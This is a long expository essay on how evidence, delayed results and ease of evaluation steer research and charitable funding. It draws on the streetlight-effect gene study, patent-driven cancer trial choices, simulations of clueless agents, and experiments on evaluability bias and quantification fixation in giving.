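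In public health, the corresponding claim is the "inverse evidence law", a phrase associated with Don Nutbeam. It holds that researchers know least about the interventions most likely to affect whole populations. *Systematic reviews of health effects of social interventions* (Ogilvie and colleagues, 2005) found this pattern in research on ways of getting people to walk or cycle instead of driving. Researchers had used the most rigorous designs less often for population-wide measures than for measures aimed at individuals, so a review that admitted only randomized trials would have missed nearly all the evidence on population-wide measures. Including the weaker studies didn't change the overall conclusions about effectiveness, but it identified measures worth studying further, such as parking charges. The finding covers one subject and doesn't show that population-wide measures work better.

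### The feedback loop

These pressures can reinforce themselves when funders choose by assessable effects:

1. A funder supports the programmes that score best on the effects she can assess.
2. Those programmes produce evidence, such as trial results, cost records and tested ways of measuring outcomes.
3. The evidence makes more of their effects assessable.
4. If the newly assessable effects are good, the same programmes score higher in the next round and attract more money.

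Suppose programme A is worth 10 and has an assessable share of 0.5, while programme B is worth 15 and has a share of 0.3. A scores 5 and B scores 4.5, so A gets the money. If each year of funding raises the funded programme's share by 0.1, A scores 9 after four years while B still scores 4.5. If the funder had instead chosen B in the first year, B's share would have risen to 0.4 and its score to 6. B would then have won every later round and scored 13.5 after six years. In this invented example, a half-point difference at the start decides where the money goes for years. The effect would be stronger if researchers also herded on topics with known results.

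The loop can also break, because evidence raises a programme's score only if it reveals benefits that the funder had left out. If it reveals harms, or shows that an expected benefit does not exist, as in the study of free sanitary products and school attendance that Greaves mentions, the score falls and money may move elsewhere. A lack of research can therefore leave a programme's score too high as well as too low.

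The no-bias defence may apply to each of the funder's choices. In every round she picks the best option on the evidence she has, and she has no justified estimate of what B's other effects are worth. If she makes a mistake, it is in the sequence of choices, because she never counts what she would learn from funding B.

### The value of finding out

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result instead of before. Suppose a familiar programme is worth 9. An unstudied one is worth 30 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and the evaluator knows only that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.6. The unstudied programme's expected value is 30*p*, which is between 3 and 18, so she cannot tell whether it is more than 9.

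Suppose that a study costing 1 would reveal what the unstudied programme is worth. She would then fund that programme if the result is good and the familiar one if not. This plan is worth 30*p* + 9 × (1 − *p*) − 1 = 8 + 21*p*, which lies between 10.1 and 20.6. For every value of *p* in her range, it is better than funding either programme without the study. An evaluator who is clueless about two programmes may therefore have a clear reason to study one of them.

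The calculation assumes that the study affects people only through its cost and its result, which is rarely true of real studies. Suppose a pilot programme's direct effect on people in one district could be anywhere from −20 to 20, and its lessons are worth 5. If the lessons benefit people in other districts, she can bracket out the people in the pilot and count the 5. If they benefit the same people, the total for that group ranges from −15 to 25, so she is clueless about it and brackets out the lessons along with the direct effects. The total would be positive across its whole range only if the lessons were worth more than 20.

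Bracketing can therefore ignore the value of learning where evaluators know least. Critics object that someone who follows it may never learn about the subjects she brackets out, whereas someone who acts on provisional guesses will make mistakes and correct them. Proponents acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of choices made over time. They designed their version for sequences of choices to stop an agent with circular rankings from trading herself into a loss, and it does not handle information that would change which effects she brackets.

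### A simulation of clueless agents

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, reports computer simulations of agents who face this problem. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, wrote the text and the code, and dan.pandori says that he reproduced the results.

In the main model, an agent has 500 turns, and on each it can try one of ten interventions or take a safe option worth 0. The interventions' true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half are harmful. Each try gives the agent a reading of that intervention's value, with an error standard deviation of 2. The simulation ran 300 times with four kinds of agent.

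| Agent | How it chooses | Average total after 500 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Has one set of odds, draws a plausible value for each intervention from them, and tries the best if it beats 0 | about 661 |
| Clueless, picks freely | Has a range of odds and picks at random among options that no other option clearly beats | about 670 |
| Clueless, plays safe | Has the same range of odds and tries an intervention only if its lowest estimate is above 0 | 0 |
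| Random | Picks any intervention at random and learns nothing | near 0 |

An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770, so the two that learned did well. The gap between 661 and 670 is noise, and its direction changes from run to run.

The cautious agent never acted in any of the 300 runs. Its estimates for each intervention initially range from −1.5 to 1.5. Because the lowest estimate is below 0, it takes the safe option, gets no readings, and faces the same range on the next turn. For the agent that picks freely, eight tries of an intervention shrink the range from 3 units wide to 1. That agent begins with eleven options it cannot rule out, has fewer than two on average by turn 100, and ends with one. Picking at random succeeds here because the agent drops options as it learns.

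None of these agents uses bracketing, but the cautious one resembles a funder who keeps paying for the programme whose value she knows. Neither could have identified a loss at the time of any single choice.

The result depends on feedback, as dan.pandori shows with a model that has none. An agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never sees the outcome. Over 200,000 draws, acting on a best guess earned 0.001 on average, the same as flipping a coin, so DiGiovanni's argument holds in this model.

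In another model, an agent chooses between staying with a familiar activity, worth 1 per turn, and entering an unfamiliar one. With probability *p* the unfamiliar activity is worth 2 per turn. Otherwise the agent loses 50 once, gains nothing that turn and goes back. Over *T* turns, entering yields *T* more than staying if the unfamiliar activity is better and 51 less if it isn't, so entering has the higher expected value when *p* is above 51/(*T* + 51). This threshold is 0.84 for 10 turns, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. An agent who knows only that *p* is between 0.15 and 0.9 therefore has a clear reason to enter with 500 turns, but not with 100.

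This toy model shows that being unable to compare single acts does not imply being unable to compare ways of acting over time. It cannot show that real altruists get useful feedback, and dan.pandori grants that whether they do is a judgement call. In the model, trying the unfamiliar activity once reveals everything that matters about it, whereas a real pilot may not reveal an activity's most important effects.

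DiGiovanni made three objections in reply. First, he had claimed only that impartial concern for consequences gives clueless people no reason to favour any option, not that they should do nothing, since they may have other reasons. Second, exploration works as it does in the model only if the agent becomes aware of all the considerations that could reverse the verdict, which is much harder than becoming aware of some new ones. Third, nobody knows how many turns there are. With *p* as low as 0.15, entering is better only if there are more than 289, so an agent who can say only that there are between 100 and 500 cannot rank the two policies either. dan.pandori answered by treating the remaining disagreement as an empirical one about how much people can reduce their cluelessness by learning.

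## How existing data and slow results steer medical research

The earlier example, in which a half-point lead decided years of grants, was hypothetical. Medical research has records long enough to show whether anything similar happens in practice. Economists have used them to study how existing data draw research toward projects already shown to be decent and, separately, how having to wait many years for results discourages research.

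### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect takes its name from an old joke in which a drunk man looks for his house key under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped it some distance away. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into social science in 1964 as "the drunkard's search", and blamed the habit of searching where it is easiest to look for much wasted effort in the behavioural sciences.

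Khurana's *Streetlight Effects* (2023) treats researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study as a psychological bias. *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a scientist's post on the blog 4gravitons, defends the tendency. It argues that scientists, unlike the drunkard looking under the streetlight, build technology. The spaces they search are too large to explore at random, so they need new tools, and these are easier to develop on problems they can already study, just as night-vision goggles are easier to build under a lamp than in the dark. This defence holds only if someone later uses the tools on the harder problems.

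*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024), a working paper revised in June 2025, presents a model in which a whole group can end up searching where data already exist, even though the agents are rational and the data are accurate.

### Why a decent option can stop the search

Each project in the model has a low, medium or high payoff. Everyone knows how likely each payoff is, but nobody initially knows the payoff of any particular project. There are at least as many agents as projects, and the game has two periods. In the first, agents choose in turn and can see which projects others took, but not what those projects pay. Everyone then learns the payoffs of the chosen projects. In the second period, agents choose again, either a project with a known payoff or a new one. Each agent earns the sum of her two payoffs. Several agents can take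 the same project without reducing what each receives, much as many scientists can build on one finding.

Suppose there are five agents and five projects, and each project yields 0 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.1. An untried project then yields 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 on average.

If nobody has data, all the projects look alike, so an agent loses nothing by choosing one that no one else has taken. The five agents cover all five projects and earn 1.9 each on average. At least one project is worth 10 with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, and the best is worth 3 with probability 0.51. In the second period everyone moves to the best project, which is worth 0.41 × 10 + 0.51 × 3, or about 5.6 on average. Each agent therefore earns about 7.5 in total.

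Now suppose everyone learns at the outset that one project pays 3. An agent who takes it in both periods earns 6. If she tries an unknown project first while the others take the known one, she earns 1.9 on average in the first period. In the second, she has a 0.1 chance of earning 10 and can otherwise take the known project for 3, so she earns 3.7 on average. Her total is 5.6, so she stays with the known project. The other four reason the same way, and nobody finds out whether any other project pays 10.

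Her experiment would have lowered her own earnings by 0.4 and raised the second-period earnings of each of the other four from 3 to 3.7, a total gain of 2.8 that she has no reason to count. An agreement to explore would not hold either. If four agents agreed to try the four unknown projects, each would expect to earn 7.3 by keeping the agreement and 7.9 by taking the known project and learning from the other three.

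| What everyone learns at the start | Average earnings per agent | Chance that someone finds a project paying 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 41% |
| One project pays 0 | 6.9 | 34% |
| One project pays 3 | 6.0 | 0% |
| One project pays 10 | 20.0 | 100% |

So the group does better after learning of a failure than after learning of a modest success. An agent playing alone would earn more with the data, 6 compared with about 4.9 without it. The group loses because people with the data stop producing information for one another.

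With the other numbers unchanged, the effect also requires the known project's medium payoff to be between 2.5 and about 4.3. Agents would explore anyway if it were lower, and settling for the known project would be best for the group as well if it were higher. Hoelzemann and colleagues also show that the effect disappears when high payoffs are very rare or very common.

Competition weakens the tendency to choose the revealed project. If that project rewards only the first three agents who choose it, the other two have to look elsewhere, and the chance of finding a project worth 10 rises from zero to 19%. If it rewards only the first agent, four look elsewhere and the chance is 34%, the same as if the revealed project had been worth nothing.

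### The experiment

To see whether people behave this way, the researchers ran the game online in December 2024 with 180 participants from a Viennese subject pool. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In some rounds everyone could see one of the gems before choosing.

Groups that saw a ruby earned about 5% less than groups that saw no gem. The share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 39 percentage points, and in rounds where a diamond existed, their chance of finding it fell by 56 percentage points (the paper's summary gives this as 56%). Seeing a topaz made no significant difference. Earnings fell much less than discoveries partly because a diamond was worth less than twice as much as a ruby.

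The researchers then limited how many players could profit from one mountain. When only the first three could, a visible ruby no longer reduced earnings significantly, but the chance of finding a diamond still fell by about 24 percentage points. That estimate is based on a small set of rounds and is significant only at the 10% level. When only the first player could profit, a visible ruby had no effect on exploration.

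### Genes and diseases

The search for the genes behind human diseases has a similar structure. There are more than 19,000 candidates, and the scientist who tests one takes a risk, while everyone can read the published result. Hoelzemann and colleagues give two cases. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, in which patients have very little HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Research then concentrated on that gene, and scientists did not identify the actual cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, found nothing promising, so scientists searched widely and identified the responsible gene in 1991. The two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

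For a systematic test, the researchers used DisGeNET, a database that scores each link between a gene and a disease by the strength of the evidence. They classed links below the 60th percentile as low in value, those between the 60th and 90th as medium, and those above the 90th as high. For each disease, they recorded the best link found by 2000, then looked at what happened up to 2019.

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* reports that diseases whose best early find was of medium value were less likely to see a later breakthrough, and waited longer for one, than diseases whose early finds were all of low value. The size of the effect is unsettled. The introduction, which gives a sample of 3,864 diseases, reports that a breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely and came 2.8 years later on average, against a mean wait of 20.2 years. The results section describes 5,519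 diseases, uses 4,760 of them in the main regressions, and reports a fall of 10.5 percentage points and a delay of 1.7 years. An earlier version of the paper gave a delay of 1.6 years, and a 17% loss of individual payoffs in its experiment.

Diseases with early medium-value finds may simply be harder. To address this, the researchers used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if laboratory mice have a counterpart, so scientists tend to reach such genes sooner, by 2.6 years on average. The share of these genes that are of medium value varies by disease. It was 7 of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. A higher share should make an early medium-value find more likely, however difficult the disease is. Economists call such an outside influence an instrumental variable.

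The estimates from this method are far larger, with breakthroughs 60 percentage points less likely and 15.9 years later, but they are hard to take at face value. The comparison group here includes the 58% of diseases in the sample for which scientists had already found a high-value gene by 2000, so much of the gap may reflect those early successes. A disease whose convenient genes include more medium ones may also have fewer high ones to find, which would delay a breakthrough even if the medium ones didn't distract scientists. Also, the DisGeNET score depends partly on how many sources support a link, so a gene can score higher because scientists kept studying it.

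Following each disease over time gives better evidence for the mechanism. After the first medium-value find, the number of new genes scientists explored per paper fell by 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Because scientists might reasonably have concluded that there was nothing better to find, the researchers also compared only diseases that did have a high-value gene by 2019. That gene still took longer to find in diseases with a medium-value early find.

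There is only limited evidence that competition offsets the harm from a medium early find. In the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers, such a find was associated with a 16.5-point fall in breakthroughs and a delay of 2.5 years. In the quarter with the most researchers, neither effect was statistically significant, as the model predicts. But the estimated delay there was 2.3 years, with a standard error of about 3 years, so crowded fields may have been affected just as much. In January 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research still listed Hoelzemann and colleagues' study as a working paper with no published version, so these estimates may change again.

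### Waiting for survival

In the gene study, scientists could test any candidate, but the data affected which ones looked attractive. Drug firms face a different problem when the outcome that matters is clear and countable but takes decades to appear.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. One, funded by the private firm Cougar Biotechnology, enrolled patients whose cancer had spread. It tracked survival for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years in total. The other, funded by the US National Cancer Institute, enrolled patients whose cancer was still localized. It tracked survival for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in total.

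A long trial reduces a drug's value to the firm more than its value to society, because it uses up time on the patent. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug firms generally file before trials begin. Suppose that the firm and society both value a benefit 5% less for each year of delay, that the drug never becomes obsolete, and that generic competitors remove all the firm's profit once the patent ends. After a 3-year trial, the firm can expect the equivalent of 10.0 years of protected sales, and society 17.1 years of use. After an 18-year trial, the firm can expect 0.8 years and society 7.9. The longer trial cuts the drug's value to society by about half and its value to the firm by 92%.

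If managers are also more impatient than society, each remaining year of sales counts for even less. Budish and colleagues model both causes and show that either one is enough to push firms toward quick projects. Society also prefers quick results, so a shortage of long trials is not by itself evidence of a distortion. The distortion is the amount by which a firm's incentive falls more than society's as trials get longer.

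A study matched US cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. About 10% of patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant organs, survive for five years, and nearly 12,000 trials enrolled such patients. About 70% of patients with localized cancer survive that long, and just over 6,000 trials enrolled them. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across all the combinations, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life at stake made little difference.

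*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in the least developed countries, presents its data as contradicting this pattern. Companies there mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these four often survive for more than five years even at stage III. But comparing types of cancer does not test whether firms neglect the early stages of a given type, and the firms may have chosen those cancers for the size of the market.

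A more serious objection is that early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs, or that patients with a better outlook may want new drugs less. To test this, Budish and colleagues needed a group of cancers for which long survival did not mean a long trial.

### When an early measurement stands in for survival

The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs, accepts blood-cell counts and related bone-marrow measures as surrogate outcomes for leukaemias and lymphomas. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used to predict a later one, and here it lets a firm finish a trial without waiting for patients to die. In a sample of 39 cancer approvals between 1990 and 2002, the agency relied on surrogates for 92% of the drugs for blood cancers and 53% of the other drugs.

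At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers. The number of trials fell as survival rose for other cancers, but not for blood cancers. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials at every survival rate.

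Patients seem to have benefited. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest.

Surrogates shorten the wait for everyone, so this comparison cannot show that firms respond to delay more than society should. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately financed trials. Each 10-point rise in survival went with 8.6% fewer publicly financed trials, and privately financed trials fell by a further 4.4%. Essentially all trials longer than 20 years with a known sponsor were publicly financed. The researchers also traced the history of all six drugs that the agency had approved to prevent cancer and found that each had relied on either a surrogate or publicly financed trials.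 Cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, reached the market on evidence that they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

They then estimated the loss from the waiting. If survival rates for other cancers had improved as those for blood cancers did, five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 points higher on average. That equals about 1.07 more years of life per patient, or 890,000 years for all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. At $100,000 per year of life, the lost years are worth $89 billion, with a 95% interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

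This figure includes the benefit of getting any drug sooner, so it does not measure the distortion alone. It also assumes that what worked for blood cancers would have worked elsewhere. The study could not separate the effect of managers' impatience from that of patent terms, so Williams (2019) cautions in *What inventions are we missing?* that the estimates are not direct evidence about patents. If patents matter little, starting the patent term when a drug reaches the market would not produce many new drugs.

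The benefit also depends on the surrogate being a good one. Prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, rises with the extent of prostate cancer but does not drive the disease. A drug could lower its level without changing survival. Relying on such a measure would attract research to treatments that may not work.

Heart disease is a more encouraging case. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded over several decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as risk factors, and later trials helped validate them. Regulators then approved most of the drugs behind the fall in heart disease deaths on evidence that they lowered one or the other. No single firm had much reason to pay for a study like Framingham, since most of the benefit would have gone to its competitors.

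### From laboratories to grant-makers

Only the work of Hoelzemann and colleagues bears on whether existing data narrow a search. Donors who read the same published charity evaluations resemble the five agents in their model, since all can see which programmes look decent and learn from whatever the others try. But a charity can usually absorb only so much money, which pushes later donors elsewhere, as competition does in the model.

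A larger difference is motive. The agents stay with the known project because they care only about their own payoffs. A donor who valued everyone's gains equally would explore, because in the worked example her experiment lowers her own payoff by 0.4 and gives the others 2.8. A foundation that controlled all five choices would send four of them to the unknown projects and average about 7.5 per grant. Restricted evaluation can undo this advantage. In the model, anyone can calculate the 2.8 because everyone knows the odds. A real donor rarely knows them, so she leaves out the value of what others would learn from her grant and chooses as the self-interested agents do.

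This pull is toward subjects that have already been studied, which need not produce early results. Developing a drug from a moderately promising gene is no quicker than developing one from an unexplored gene. The gene study therefore supports the claim that evidence attracts further work, but it provides little evidence about a preference for early results.

The cancer study separates the effect of late results from that of hard-to-measure results better than most evidence on charities could, because survival is as measurable as any outcome in medicine. But it is about firms, which count profits. A firm may know that a preventive drug would do more good and still pass it over because it would earn less, so its managers are not overlooking the benefit by mistake. Expiring patents are half of the study's explanation, and they don't affect grant-makers. Impatience might affect grant-makers,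 but the study does not show how much of the effect it causes. Publicly financed trials also became rarer as survival rose, and some of that decline reflects a sound preference for earlier benefits.

The finding about surrogates is easier to apply elsewhere, because it does not depend on why a funder dislikes waiting. A validated early measure makes a distant effect assessable sooner, and economists have built comparable indices for social programmes. But finding out whether an early measure predicts the later outcome takes decades of follow-up, and a funder who counts only assessable effects has little reason to pay for it.

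## Why people give more weight to what is easy to judge

The drug firms and the players in the mountain game pursued their own interests with the facts they had. Psychologists have studied a different cause of skewed choices, in which people have the important information but give it little weight because they find it hard to judge. This would be a bias by the evaluator's own standards, since she would reject the choice on reflection.

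### The two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors in a used book store, planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students judged the two side by side (joint evaluation), while others saw only one (separate evaluation).

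Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for A or $20 for B, while students who saw both offered more for B. The difference between the two groups who saw one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the preference for B among those who saw both was very clear, and so was the overall reversal.

Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are harder than others to judge on their own. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When students saw only one dictionary, they therefore based the price on its cover. When they saw both, they could tell that one had twice as many entries.

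He found the same pattern when 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered, on average, $26,800 to the experienced one or $32,700 to the one with better grades. Students who saw both offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the other. The students also said they had a much clearer idea of how good the grades were than of how much experience the programs represented.

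### Why an attribute needs a reference point

A person can know a number exactly without knowing whether it is good. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), gives the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room costs $50 in a country whose prices she does not know. She understands the price but cannot tell whether it is a bargain.

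They tested this by asking 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student read that she had scored 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave her 5.1 for the lowest score and 5.8 for the highest. Students who also knew that the average was 1,250 gave her 4.6 and 6.8. Those who knew instead that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave her 3.0 and 8.3.

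The same 300-point difference changed the rating by 0.7, 2.3 or 5.3, depending on what the students knew about the scale. People give less weight to an attribute when they have no reference point for it, because they rate nearly every value of it as middling. The attribute then does little to separate good options from bad ones, so their choices depend mostly on the other attributes.

If this is right, giving people a reference point should remove the reversal. Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held 20 discs instead of 5. He told half the students that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

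| What students knew about distortion | How they judged the players | Offer for better sound, 5 discs | Offer for worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the market range | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the market range | One alone | $222 | $177 |

With the range, students preferred the better sound however they judged the players.

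Hsee also created a reversal by explaining only one attribute. He gave 98 students unexplained ratings of two televisions for picture clarity (90 and 40) and warranty (9 and 18). Students offered more for the television with the clearer picture, whether they saw one television or both. When he explained that the warranty rating was its length in months, students who saw one television tended to offer more for the longer warranty, while those who saw both still preferred the clearer picture. Something similar could happen if a funder learns what counts as a good result on one outcome but not on another.

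Ease of judgement in this sense differs from assessability. It depends on whether the person deciding knows how good a result of a given size is, so a charity's results can be assessable and still hard for a donor to judge.

### Overhead and lives saved

Most people have a sense of whether a charity that spends 5% or 60% of its money on administration has high overhead, but few know how many lives a good charity saves for $1,000. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) therefore tested whether donors give too much weight to overhead. They define evaluability bias as the tendency to weight an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate instead of by criteria that people consider more relevant on reflection.

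In the first study, 94 Americans recruited online said how much they would give, up to $500, to charities described by overhead and by lives saved per $1,000. The third study, with 84 people, used tons of carbon dioxide instead of lives. The table shows the average gifts.

| Charity | Gift when seen alone | Gift when seen beside the other charity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% overhead, 5 lives | $156 | $310 |
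| 5% overhead, 2 lives | $254 | $102 |
| 60% overhead, 500 tons | $129 | $240 |
| 5% overhead, 200 tons | $230 | $181 |

In both studies, people who saw only one charity gave more if it had low overhead. In one study, people who saw both charities gave three times as much to the one that saved more lives. In the other, they gave more to the one that cut more carbon, but the difference was not statistically significant.

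These results could also mean that donors simply prefer low overhead. To test this, Caviola and colleagues ran a second study with 201 people and four charities. Three saved 5 lives per $1,000, with overheads of 5%, 30% and 90%. The fourth saved 2 lives per $1,000, with an overhead of 5%.

When each person saw only one charity, gifts to the three effective charities fell as overhead rose, from $284 to $192 to $117. The ineffective charity with 5% overhead received $316, not significantly different from the $284 given to the effective charity with 5% overhead. Because these two had the same overhead, a preference for low overhead cannot explain why people gave no more to the one that saved two and a half times as many lives.

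In joint evaluation, people saw one of the effective charities next to the ineffective one. The effective charity received $358 when its overhead was 5%, $294 when it was 30% and $241 when it was 90%. Donors who cared only about lives would have given the same amount at every overhead level, because the number of lives saved per $1,000 already accounts for administrative costs. Caviola and colleagues conclude that donors value low overhead for its own sake, though they cannot rule out that donors took high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption.

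Raising overhead from 5% to 90% reduced gifts by 59% in separate evaluation and by 33% in joint evaluation. People could give at most $500 across both charities in joint evaluation, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that a good part of the weight donors give to overhead reflects a preference that remains when they compare charities, and that the size of the reversal overstates how mistaken donors are. Caviola and colleagues accept that their studies do not show that people misjudge their own values.

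The fourth study tested whether overhead is easy to judge because a percentage has a natural top and bottom, as Caviola and colleagues suspected. They told some of 143 people that a charity with 5% overhead saved "2 lives", and others that it saved 2 out of every 10 people at risk. The average gift was $287 in the first group and $224 in the second. The reference point changed how much people gave, but the study doesn't show that it improved their decisions. Two lives are worth the same whether 10 or 1,000 people were at risk, so a ratio can make a result easier to judge by adding information irrelevant to its value.

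### How well the findings replicate

All four studies used hypothetical gifts and fairly small samples. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first study with 250 people in Britain and gave real charities 5% of the amounts they named. Half judged charities that saved human lives, and the rest judged charities that saved animals.

For human lives, people who saw only one charity gave £79 to the low-overhead one and £65 to the more effective one, while people who saw both gave £35 and £65. The reversal is clear, but the evidence for a difference in separate evaluation is weak. Spiteri reports p = 0.045 for it, which matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The pattern for animals was similar but weaker. The low-overhead charity received £62 and the more effective one £48 in separate evaluation, compared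 with £41 and £59 in joint evaluation. Spiteri suggests that people may have imagined different kinds of animal.

Hsee (1998) reported that people may value the lesser of two options more highly when they judge each one alone. They valued seven ounces of ice cream in an overfilled small cup above eight ounces in an underfilled large cup. They also valued a dinner set of 24 intact pieces above one that had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options together.

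In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of these studies with 403 people and called the replication mostly successful. The preference for less in separate evaluation appeared in all three, at 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original. The preference for more in joint evaluation was weaker. The two studies that tested it gave estimates of 0.33 and 0.09, the second not distinguishable from zero. The original estimates were 0.92 and 0.37, but the researchers calculated the two sets of figures differently.

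SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk on this replication, raises the possibility that the supposed mechanism is wrong. Under the evaluability hypothesis, comparing the options should make the larger one look clearly better, but in one of these studies it hardly did. The doubt seems less serious for the charity experiments, because Caviola and colleagues and Spiteri both found that people strongly preferred the charity that saved more human lives once they could compare charities.

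Comparison may also mislead people. Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference between them will affect their happiness. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's studies with 824 people and got mixed results. In the first, people who compared selling 80 books with selling 160 expected a bigger difference in happiness than people who considered only one of the numbers. In the second, about copying out lists of pleasant or unpleasant words, the effect did not appear consistently. So comparing options may be the better way to notice which charity saves more lives, but it is not always the more accurate way to judge.

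### Numbers beside words

In the charity experiments, the neglected attribute was a number, but other research shows that people can also give numbers too much weight. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 people. In nearly all of them, people weighed two options, each better on one attribute. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words, symbols or a bar graph. People tended to favour the option that was better on the numerical attribute, which Chang and colleagues call quantification fixation.

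The eight main experiments had 9,303 participants. The table shows the share of people who chose a particular option when its strong point was given in numbers, and the share who chose it when its weak point was.

| Option | Strong point in numbers | Weak point in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating but a higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with a better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
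| Conference site with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance but less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker with a better score on a maths game | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with a better score for finances, chosen in person | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Park project with a larger benefit but lower efficiency | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Charity with a better score for finances, chosen by a national sample | 56.0% | 25.9% |

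The shifts range from 9 to 30 percentage points, and most are between 12 and 22. Most of the reported effects have a Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, between 0.25 and 0.4, which researchers usually class as small to medium.

The experiment on promoting an employee gives the best evidence that this is an error by people's own standards. The researchers told participants exactly what each phrase meant, for example that "almost certain" was 95%, so the words and numbers carried the same information and the format should not have affected the choice. When both attributes were in words, 32.7% chose the employee who was more likely to advance. When both were in numbers, 27.9% did, which was not a significant difference. When only one attribute was in numbers, the share rose to 44.2% or fell to 21.8%, depending on which attribute it was.

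The error can also cost money. In the experiment with the maths game, participants earned a bonus based on how well their chosen worker did in a quiz. Maths scores predicted quiz results better than scores on a game about angles, and participants who saw the angles scores as numbers earned 6% less.

Chang and colleagues attribute the pattern to comparison fluency, the felt and actual ease of using information to judge differences. Most people find it easier to see how far apart 75 and 25 are than to compare two bars or two phrases, so they rely more on the numbers. The researchers tested this by replacing 75/100 and 25/100 in the park experiment with 51/68 and 23/92, which are equal in value but harder to compare. The 9-point shift toward the attribute shown in numbers disappeared, and people shifted about 6 points in the opposite direction.

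They also tested other explanations. Putting an attribute in numbers did not make people treat it as more important, and the effect persisted when the numbers were ranges instead of exact figures. The researchers cannot tell whether the effect arises because numbers are easier to use or because they only feel easier.

Quantification fixation can also arise when people judge one option alone. The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* describe an experiment in which 1,000 people saw one hotel and decided whether to book it. For a 5-star hotel at $400 a night, 72.4% would book when the rating was in numbers and the price in cash symbols, and 40.2% would when the formats were swapped. For a 3-star hotel at $100, the format made no significant difference (49.6% and 45.4%), although fixation on numbers should have made the hotel more attractive when its low price was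 in figures. The result for the 5-star hotel may partly reflect how people react to "$400" compared with four cash symbols. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and used other formats in their later experiments, but they did not repeat the single-option test with them.

### Why the remedies differ

Comparing options side by side corrects the evaluability bias because each option gives the other a reference point. It does not correct quantification fixation, which appeared in side-by-side choices throughout the main experiments. A donor who compares two charities side by side, with lives saved given in numbers and effects on local government described in words, will notice which charity saves more lives but will probably give too little weight to the effects on local government.

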